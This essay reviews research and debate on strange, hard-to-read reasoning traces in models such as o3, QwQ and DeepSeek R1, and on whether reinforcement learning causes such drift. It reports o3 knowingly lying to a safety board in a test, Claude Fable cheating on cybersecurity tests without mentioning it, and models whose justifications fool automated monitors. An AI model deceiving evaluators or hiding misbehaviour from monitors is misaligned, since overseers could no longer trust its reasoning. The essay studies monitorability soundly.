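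When Jose let QwQ continue from the cut, it very often wrote as much new reasoning as he had removed, or more, which suggests that it doesn't need those particular passages. He therefore demanded an immediate answer instead. It would be useful to know whether the longer attempts were as accurate as the originals and easier to read. If so, the model needed further reasoning but not the strange text. Cutting the trace mid-sentence may also have hurt accuracy, although Jose doubted it because the traces rarely had clear sentences by that stage.

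### Whether stranger traces do better

If a model had developed a dialect that worked better than English, its least legible attempts at a question should be correct most often. Jose tested this by having QwQ answer each question 100 times and measuring the correlation between legibility and correctness within each question. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, since harder questions lead to both stranger text and more mistakes.

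The correlation between legibility and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of 0.061, which Jose treats as close to zero. With 100 attempts per question, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, but the standard error of the average over the set's 198 questions is only about 0.007, so 0.061 may not be pure chance, though it is small. If half the attempts were legible and half the answers were right, accuracy would differ by about six percentage points between legible and illegible attempts, such as 53% against 47%. An unreliable legibility score would make the measured correlation smaller than the true one.

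The result counts against the strange text being a code much more effective than English, but it doesn't show that QwQ could do without the text in the attempts where it appears. A model could depend on odd text that gives it no advantage over attempts in plain language, just as people on crutches walk no better than people without them but would fall if they lost them. Jose reconciles the correlation with his truncation test in roughly this way, although the test has so many other problems that there is little need to reconcile the two.

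Lbernick described another test in a comment on Jose's post. Lbernick gave QwQ a complete trace instead of a cut one, generated several answers from it, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's average on the same question without a supplied trace. Answers were more often correct when the trace was more illegible, but this effect disappeared once lbernick controlled for length. Longer traces contain more reasoning of every kind, and they also contain more illegible text because QwQ's writing gets worse as it goes on. The experiment shows how easily an effect of length can be mistaken for a benefit of strange text, but it is informal evidence because lbernick didn't write it up in full, given the doubts about the scores.

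### Measures of causal importance

Researchers have also measured how much answers depend on reasoning in general. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures that would be useful here. Their measure of causal importance, CIR, repeats Jose's cut at every point in a trace. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

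CIR = (1 / T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the model has effectively settled on its answer before it starts to reason, every pₖ is close to p_T and CIR is near zero. If the answer becomes likely only at the end, CIR is high.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), checks whether another model can follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. A trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

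A trace written in private shorthand that only the model understands should have high CIR, because the answer depends on it, and low SR, because GPT-4o-mini can't follow it. Text that is only a useless habit should have low CIR, whether or not an outsider can read it.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-based reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle tasks. During training, CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning the reasoning barely affected the answer. On one task that involves rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to vague plans or restatements of the instructions.

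To check whether the model needed such reasoning, the researchers trained another copy to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the two copies performed about equally well, and their accuracy differed by 0.053 on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning gave an advantage of 0.18. This is stronger evidence than truncation alone because the copy that answered directly could adapt during training to working without a trace.

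The model in these experiments therefore mostly did not use its unclear reasoning either, as one would expect of a by-product but not of a code. The study shows that outcome-based training can leave a trace with little influence on the answer. But the model was small, the tasks were short puzzles, and the traces were vague English with no odd vocabulary, unlike the strange text found in o3 or QwQ.

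The fault was also easy to correct. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on traces from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 traces, CIR at the end of training rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy had levelled off at about 0.3 without the traces, but reached between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets of traces. Adding either measure to the reward also made the reasoning clearer and more influential, without reducing accuracy.

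CIR has some of the same weaknesses as Jose's test. Cutting a trace removes both content and computing time, and an abrupt request for an answer may disrupt the model. CIR could still help locate strange text that does nothing. If pₖ stays level throughout a passage of "disclaim disclaim illusions" and starts to rise when plain English resumes, the passage probably wasn't bringing the model closer to its answer.

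Single tokens can also have large effects. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for tokens that sharply reduce a model's chance of reaching the right answer. When the researchers deleted one such token from failed mathematics traces and let the model continue from there, many of the attempts recovered. In one trace, the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself without any help.

The same method could measure whether a strange word helps. Researchers would stop a trace just before the word, then sample many continuations that begin with the word and many that begin with some other likely token. The model might have written any of these continuations, so unfamiliarity would be much less of a problem than it is with deletion. The word should raise the success rate if it carries needed content or gives the model computing time, and should make no difference if it is a spandrel.

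### Removing the words and retraining

Commenters on Jose's post proposed solving the problem of unfamiliar text more thoroughly by letting the model get used to the change. In Biddulph's proposal, researchers would sample traces and answers from the model, delete the illegible tokens, fine-tune the model on the edited traces with the original answers, and then measure its accuracy. If the strange text conveyed nothing, the retrained model should do about as well as before. Biddulph also suggested replacing the tokens with dots, in case the model had been using them for computing time.

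The two versions together would separate the three senses of "useful":

| Traces used for retraining | The words carry content | The words give computing time | The model is only used to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange words deleted | Loss | Loss | No lasting loss |
| Strange words replaced by dots | Loss | Little or no loss | No lasting loss |

The experiment would also need a copy of the model fine-tuned on its unedited traces, since fine-tuning can change accuracy by itself.

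Roger had already run a similar test on readable reasoning. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet on paraphrased versions of its reasoning didn't reduce its performance. A paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but changes the wording, so it should destroy any message hidden in the choice of words. This is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't relying on such a message, but the result may not apply to reasoning that is hard to read.

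For the models in Jose's study, Roger predicted with 90% confidence that deleting the illegible text and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3%, and guessed that careful editing could bring the loss below 1%. Jose had wanted to run this experiment but never did. He guessed that the loss would exceed 3% where traces were at least as illegible as o3's are on average, though it would certainly be smaller than the loss in his truncation test.

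The two predictions could both be right, because Roger was writing about models such as QwQ, and Jose about models with traces as strange as o3's. Jose said that QwQ's and R1's traces are fairly legible about half the time. He also cites earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning reduced performance by about 3–4%, which makes the 3% threshold quite low. If rewording alone can reduce performance that much, a 4% loss after deleting strange words would be weak evidence that those words carried content.

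Jose expects a larger loss mainly because he thinks an editor will delete the wrong words. In one of his examples, the phrase "three product calculation" appears inside a stretch of nonsense, and the correct answer is three. When he asked a version of Claude to explain the passage, it reported only that it was confused. An automatic editor might therefore delete the whole passage, including the answer. An experimenter could instead sort the words before deleting any. Bronson Schoen thinks that o3's long repeated strings almost certainly do nothing, but that some single uses of words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" do help. nostalgebraist agrees that removing every use would probably do harm. Deleting only the repeated strings in one version and only the single words in another would test both parts of Schoen's view.

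Nobody seems to have published this experiment for strange text. The closest published work is *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), which deleted tokens from ordinary reasoning and trained other models on what was left. The method tries deleting each token in turn, removes the one whose absence least reduces the probability of the remaining text and the answer, and repeats. Models trained on these shortened traces did better than models trained on traces shortened to the same length in other ways.

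The deletions mostly spared equations and mathematical symbols but removed pronouns and other references early. Even after the researchers removed 30% of the tokens, most of the damage was superficial. They also tried keeping the tokens that were hardest for a model to predict, but this worked badly when they removed a lot of text. So in ordinary traces, a token that is hard to predict isn't necessarily important.

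The choice of objective matters when applying this method to strange text. The standard objective counts the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. A stray token with a log-probability of −16 lowers the total log-probability by 16, so the method would tend to delete it early, whether or not it helped the model. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also test a version that counts only the probability of the answer, which would avoid this problem.

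The test would have to use hard problems too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on swapped traces, whose reasoning doesn't fit the problem. As the problems needed more operations, their accuracy fell sharply compared with that of models trained on correct traces. A model can apparently learn to manage without relevant reasoning when a problem is short enough to solve internally. If researchers retrained QwQ on easy questions and found no loss, they would learn little about whether the strange text helps on hard ones.

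Only OpenAI could do the full experiment on o3. One commenter found that OpenAI doesn't let users change the probabilities of particular words in its reasoning models, which would have been an easy way to suppress "disclaim". Schoen reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b doesn't use the odd vocabulary, so outsiders can't study it in place of o3.

### o3 reading its own words

Users can ask o3 what its words mean. Nostalgebraist asked it to think about the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it had worked the phrase out. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle. It counted the letters in each word and converted the counts to letters, replaced the words with synonyms and took their initials, and shifted letters along the alphabet.

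None of this revealed a hidden meaning. o3 then suggested that the phrase might not have one, and in the same sentence began to repeat it. By nostalgebraist's count, it wrote one 14-word string 14 times before adding "(lol)" and going back to ciphers. It later produced several more loops of about ten copies each. In the trace, o3 never mentioned that it was now producing the same kind of text it was trying to explain.

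Another user found that o3 seemed to overlook these words in a prompt. The user inserted strings such as "marinade disclaim illusions" into a request for a new kind of sudoku, and the visible reasoning didn't mention them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 described the words as a stylistic choice. The user suggested that o3's odd words work like padding that nudges the model's internal state in some simple direction but has no meaning or grammar.

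The comparison used a single pair of prompts, and another commenter had trouble reproducing it. Given the same "glitch" prompt, o3 mentioned only that it wanted a "glitchy feel". A glitch-themed puzzle is a more natural request than one about disclaiming, which could explain why o3 took up one set of words and not the other. Given near-synonyms of its own words, such as "renounce" and "visions", o3 made one brief and inaccurate remark about renouncing references. Users see only a summary of the reasoning, so o3 may have commented on the words in text that the summary left out.

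The user who suggested padding later found evidence against it in the published transcripts. In a test of deliberate underperformance, "marinade" appears 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Pure padding would not need a fixed word order. A word that nearly always ends the same phrase can also add little information, because the preceding words predict it. The count fits a verbal reflex better than padding or a code, though many of the copies may come from loops in a few transcripts.

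Schoen's objection applies to all these experiments. He sees no reason why o3's failure to explain words it reads in a prompt should indicate whether it can use them when it writes them while reasoning. People also follow many grammar rules that they can't state. Nostalgebraist admitted that the evidence wasn't very convincing, but pointed out that in the puzzle trace o3 was analysing the phrase and producing it within the same stretch of reasoning, and still didn't connect the two.

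That makes it less likely that the phrase as a whole has a meaning o3 can draw on. It is much weaker evidence about single words, because Nostalgebraist's string is a list with no sentence around it, and even a word with a clear private meaning would be hard to recognise there. OpenAI could test single words more directly by replacing "watchers" with "overseers" in the middle of real traces and letting o3 continue. If o3 continued the same way as before with "overseers" but differently with an unrelated noun, it would be using the word's meaning, whether or not it could explain it.

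## Whether strange text is the usual result of reinforcement learning

The best-documented odd vocabulary comes from OpenAI's models alone. If reinforcement learning produces a private dialect by default, one should also appear in models from many other companies. Either OpenAI's training was unusual, or other developers have done more to keep their models' reasoning in plain English.

### R1-Zero's mixed languages

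R1-Zero is the closest thing to a public test of reinforcement learning on its own. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, so the reward didn't depend on how the reasoning was worded.

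Reinforcement learning raised V3-Base's accuracy on AIME problems from 15.6% to 77.9%. But DeepSeek reports that the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It suspects the mixing came from V3-Base's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

This suggests that outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce clean prose in one language. It is weaker evidence for private shorthand, because a Chinese word used in its dictionary sense isn't private.

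R1-Zero's training also left a lot of room for drift, even with a KL penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty only compared the model with a recent version of itself. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 of these periods. A token whose probability rose by half in each period would end up about 38,000 times as likely.

Some words became far more common during training but kept their ordinary meaning. DeepSeek counted ten words that people use when checking their work, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the increase.

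### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable traces before any reinforcement learning. To make them, it sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the remaining traces, with instructions to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators also corrected R1-Zero's traces. Much of the reasoning was still R1-Zero's own, reworded more readably, although Schoen has described this stage as fine-tuning on human reasoning.

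During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace.

A trace of 5,000 words with 100 in Chinese would score 0.98, and DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. The formula penalises foreign words but not strange English, so o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions" would score 1. If R1 doesn't write like o3, the rewritten starting traces could be the reason, but the language reward isn't.

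Even after these measures, some of the output was still "chaotic and difficult to read" when DeepSeek sampled from the resulting model to create more training data. DeepSeek filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and used about 600,000 of the remaining ones for another round of fine-tuning. In the last round of reinforcement learning, it lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures made the text incoherent. It also used a reward model that checked whole responses, including the reasoning, for harmful content.

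DeepSeek put pressure on R1's reasoning text at every stage, so R1's readable traces tell us little about what reinforcement learning does by default.

### What readability cost

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The reward kept the model's language consistent during training, whereas without it the model steadily mixed languages more. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

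The small model was trained on the same starting traces as R1, but it didn't stay in one language once reinforcement learning began. This counts against the idea that starting with readable traces is enough to keep later ones readable, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model that knows two languages well.

The slight drop in programming performance doesn't show that mixed language was an efficient code. 1a3orn points out that a model could lose the language reward by copying somebody's shorthand from its training text. Forcing that model to write standard prose might hurt its performance too, even though it hadn't invented the shorthand.

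DeepSeek also published scores for R1-Zero and for successive stages of R1:

| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on readable traces | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
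| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The model in the second column is V3-Base after fine-tuning, before any of the reinforcement learning that made R1-Zero good at mathematics. So the fall from the first column to the second wasn't caused by making the text more readable. DeepSeek attributes the model's weaker reasoning to the small number of starting traces.

The final R1 is a fairer comparison. It did better than R1-Zero on three of the five tests but still trailed it by about nine points on CNMO and four on GPQA. Making the reasoning readable could account for some of that gap. But R1-Zero also had much more training, about 101,000 GPU hours compared with 41,000 for R1, and all of it went into reasoning tasks.

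### Schoen's case for drift by default

In an exchange with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn in April 2026, Schoen argued that outcome-based reinforcement learning changes what words mean unless a developer does something to prevent it. He also expects some compression, because most developers penalise length, but thinks changes of meaning are harder for readers to deal with. He doesn't predict a wholly new language or loops like o3's. On The Cognitive Revolution, he compared the traces to notes on his phone, which he only partly understands when he rereads them.

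His evidence includes o3's changing vocabulary before safety training, R1-Zero's poor readability, and the gibberish that Meta had to filter out of the Code World Model's training. He also cites research on models that predate reasoning models, in which more legible solutions came with some loss of accuracy.

Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that clean traces worry him more than odd ones, because odd wording suggests that nobody trained the model very hard to make its reasoning look good. If he is right, a clean trace is a reason to ask how the developer trained the model. He accepts that the correlation isn't perfect. o3 is a partial exception, since OpenAI fine-tuned it on reasoning text during safety training and its traces apparently became stranger.

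### The case that o3 is an outlier

Nostalgebraist thinks o3's traces are unusual. In nostalgebraist's experience, the traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and LongCat are all much closer to ordinary English, although some of these models are more capable than o3 and some probably had more reinforcement learning. Even the o3 traces from before safety training, which lack the loops, seemed less legible to nostalgebraist than those of any other model, including R1-Zero.

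nostalgebraist gave R1 the chemistry question that had led o3 to write "Use bridging illusions". R1 wrote at length, in complete sentences, about whether it had misread the name of a compound. nostalgebraist argues that if o3's style were the default result of reinforcement learning, some other company that used a simple training recipe and didn't care much about legibility should have ended up with it too.

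Jose's study found a mean illegibility of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the models distilled from R1. Nostalgebraist notes that if these figures are trusted, DeepSeek's measures made little difference. But the R1 score came from a faulty host, and nobody has checked the host that served R1-Zero, so the comparison can't support either side.

Neither nostalgebraist nor 1a3orn claims that models write clean English by default. Nostalgebraist thinks the style of a trace depends on details of the training and on the text the model starts from, rather than on the need to solve hard problems. 1a3orn emphasises midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers can show a model many reasoning traces. These traces may come from the developer's previous model, so a style can persist from one generation to the next.

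Other companies have strong models with readable traces, so a model doesn't need o3's vocabulary to reason well. Schoen agrees and has never argued that o3's language is optimal. He argues only that a developer who wants both readable traces and high performance has to train for them.

### How many independent cases there are

1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models largely on traces from o3, which would explain why they share some of its odd words. If so, the strange language in OpenAI's models counts as one piece of evidence rather than several. When a commenter asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter out the strange traces first, 1a3orn guessed that the company had filtered them lightly and was wary of doing more.

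Inheritance from o3's traces doesn't fully explain the strange text in OpenAI's models, though. Foreign script was far more common in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning than in GPT-5's, so something else must have caused the increase.

The readable families aren't all independent either. Models often learn from text written by other models, sometimes by accident. DeepSeek says V3-Base's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also says the data exposed V3-Base to a lot of reasoning, so even R1-Zero had seen reasoning before its reinforcement learning began.

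Suppose each independent line of models has a 50% chance of staying readable. The chance that all of them stay readable is then about 0.2% for nine lines and 12.5% for three. Nostalgebraist's list of nine families is therefore strong evidence against a default drift into strange text only if most of those families learned their style separately.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

For a while, Claude looked like a good test of the two views. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it used to apply reinforcement learning directly to Claude's reasoning text but stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. Those models were still trained on earlier models' traces before their own reinforcement learning. Their reasoning remained readable, which nostalgebraist took as evidence that training on such traces first can be enough to keep it that way.

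But Anthropic accidentally sent the reasoning of several recent models to the grader in some training episodes. The grader had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning, but it might still have given higher marks when the reasoning looked careful and polite. These models therefore can't show what happens when grading puts no pressure on the trace.

Schoen has long argued that Claude's traces show clear signs of such pressure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at first disagreed but, according to Schoen, seems to have changed his mind. Greenblatt now guesses that leaks of this kind, or spillover, have affected every Claude model, and that every one has had substantial training on its reasoning. Spillover can happen because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write polite answers may also make its reasoning more polite.

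Nostalgebraist doubts that the accident explains Claude's readability. If OpenAI's deliberate fine-tuning on reasoning text made o3 less readable, an uninstructed grader that sometimes receives the reasoning might not make Claude more readable. Schoen replies that the two kinds of pressure differ, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate particular traces, whereas a grader can reward any trait it is biased toward. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's grader changed the traces.

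The two sides also disagree about how to classify Anthropic's fine-tuning of a new model on an old model's readable traces. Greenblatt, whom Schoen quotes in support, counts it as training on the reasoning, while nostalgebraist considers it a good starting point. Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about what would happen if the model then went through a lot of reinforcement learning and no grader ever saw its traces.

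DeepSeek's test on the 7-billion-parameter model supports Schoen here, because the model's language started out readable but became more mixed. Yu and colleagues' experiments are evidence against Schoen's view, since their 3-billion-parameter model became vague under outcome-based training but didn't develop an odd vocabulary. All these models are much smaller than Claude or o3.

### Explanations that fit any result

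Nostalgebraist complained that Schoen's view seems to fit any observation. On his reading, Schoen treats illegible traces as evidence for drift by default, and explains legible ones by saying that the developer must have used countermeasures, or might have. Schoen had cited Jose's results for R1 as evidence of illegibility, but when nostalgebraist said that R1 was readable, Schoen pointed to DeepSeek's countermeasures.

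Schoen answered that there was no contradiction. R1-Zero had the problem, DeepSeek took steps to fix it, and Jose found that some of it remained in R1. The replication on another host has since removed most of the support for Jose's finding, but the evidence for R1-Zero's problems doesn't depend on that study. Schoen thinks readable traces from models such as Gemini and Grok, whose developers haven't said how they treat reasoning text, shouldn't count as evidence either way.

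He made a similar complaint about the other side. He argued that blaming a bad host for one model's strange text, a flawed training run for another's and inherited traces for a third's can explain each case afterwards, but wouldn't have predicted the foreign script in GPT-5.3-Codex. He compared this to adding epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once used to rescue a failing theory of the planets.

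Both complaints are fair. A developer could test the two views by training copies of one model from the same readable traces, hiding their reasoning from every grader, and saving checkpoints during training. If Schoen is right, words will shift further in meaning as training goes on in most such experiments. If Nostalgebraist is right, the result will depend heavily on the starting traces and settings, and many models will stay readable. To separate drift from sampling faults, the developer would also need to use a moderate temperature and check the serving software.

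### How newer models compare

The published traces from the GPT-5 series vary. A commenter in the exchange pointed out that METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain "marinade" and "illusions". The commenter also found two GPT-5.2 traces with a similar style but none of o3's odd words. Schoen says that the newer GPT-5-type models reason in something much closer to polished assistant English, which makes him suspect that OpenAI put pressure on their traces.

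Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that the phrase "let's craft", which o3 often writes before composing an answer, has persisted through several generations of models. He also described very long runs of dots or other repeated tokens in traces from GPT-5 onwards. Experiments on open models suggest that such filler can sometimes give a model useful computing time, even though it looks like a loop.

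| Models | Known pressure on reasoning text | Reported style |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | None on wording | Hard to read, with mixed languages |
| R1 | Rewritten starting traces, language reward, filtering | Mostly fluent on a sound host |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Language reward and length penalty | Clipped late in traces, with a little Chinese |
| o3 | Fine-tuning on safety reasoning | Odd vocabulary and loops |
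| GPT-5 series | Unclear | Some of o3's words, later more ordinary English, foreign script in GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Claude 4.5 and later | Fine-tuning on earlier traces, accidental exposure to graders in several models | Readable |
| Gemini and Grok | Unclear | Readable, according to nostalgebraist |

1a3orn saw no random-looking text in traces from other open-weight models either, including Ling and MiniMax. These impressions date from April 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, whose users complain of private terminology in long tasks. OpenAI reported no steganography in GPT-6 Astra, but its traces could still be hard to read, since odd words don't have to hide a message.

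The models whose training outsiders know best sometimes depart from clean English, but in different ways. R1-Zero mixed languages, V3.2 dropped words, and Meta's model produced rare, senseless tokens. Only OpenAI's models are known for using a small set of English words, such as "vantage" and "illusions", in so many ways.

### Readable traces can reveal less

Monitorability is how well a trace lets a reader detect what a model is doing and why, especially when the model is misbehaving. Legible traces are often more monitorable, but readers can learn a lot from some strange traces and little from some readable ones.

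o3 gives an example of a strange but revealing trace. On The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen and Labenz went through a transcript from before o3's safety training, in which the model fills out a survey about the powers it would like a future version of itself to have. It then has to send the same answers to a safety board that supposedly can't see the originals and will penalise a model that seems too eager for power. Amid talk of "vantage" and "illusions", o3 writes that "this is obviously a disguised test of deception", and then lies to the board anyway. A reader can spot the deception without knowing what "vantage" means.

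Claude Fable may be an example of the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheated on cybersecurity tests and how often they mentioned the cheating in their reasoning. According to Schoen, Fable was the least likely to mention it. He isn't sure whether the model was hiding what it knew or had reasoned its way into believing it wasn't cheating.

Training can encourage the second of these without making the text harder to read. Schoen cites *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, a study of models whose rewards conflict with their stated principles. As the conflict grew, the models wrote more elaborate justifications for doing what the reward favoured, and they fooled an automated monitor more often. A language-consistency reward wouldn't detect this, because a dishonest justification in good English scores 1.

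Readable text can also be hard to monitor because of its length. In one AISI cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos Preview, the reasoning for a single attempt was about 100 million tokens long. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read it, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work. AISI used other models to find the important passages, but even those added up to an enormous amount of text.

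### Which traces outsiders can read

Much of the detailed evidence concerns DeepSeek and Qwen because anyone with enough computing power can run their open-weight models and read the reasoning in full. Users of the leading closed models normally see only a summary, which is poor evidence of how tidy the original trace is. Schoen has compared some summaries with the original traces and found the summaries euphemistic. In one example, which he paraphrased, the trace described a challenge as annoying and the summary described it as exciting.

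The people in this dispute have also read reasoning from different models. Schoen has probably read more unedited reasoning than almost anyone, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that most of it came from OpenAI. Nostalgebraist has used DeepSeek's models heavily, while 1a3orn has concentrated on open-weight models and knows OpenAI's models mainly from published excerpts. Each side's idea of a normal trace may partly reflect the models its members know best.

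Published excerpts are a biased sample, because evaluators tend to publish traces that show misbehaviour or something else worth reporting. Schoen says the scheming study nearly always paired its chosen examples with randomly selected ones. That makes its evidence about o3 more reliable, but two GPT-5.2 traces at the end of a paper can't show how often that model writes strangely.

Word counts would allow a fairer comparison than excerpts. Researchers could give the same GPQA questions to a range of open-weight models and compare how often words appear in their reasoning and in web text from 2017, as OpenAI and Apollo did for o3. This might show that models with a reputation for plain English also overuse words that are as easy to miss as o3's "scoreboard".
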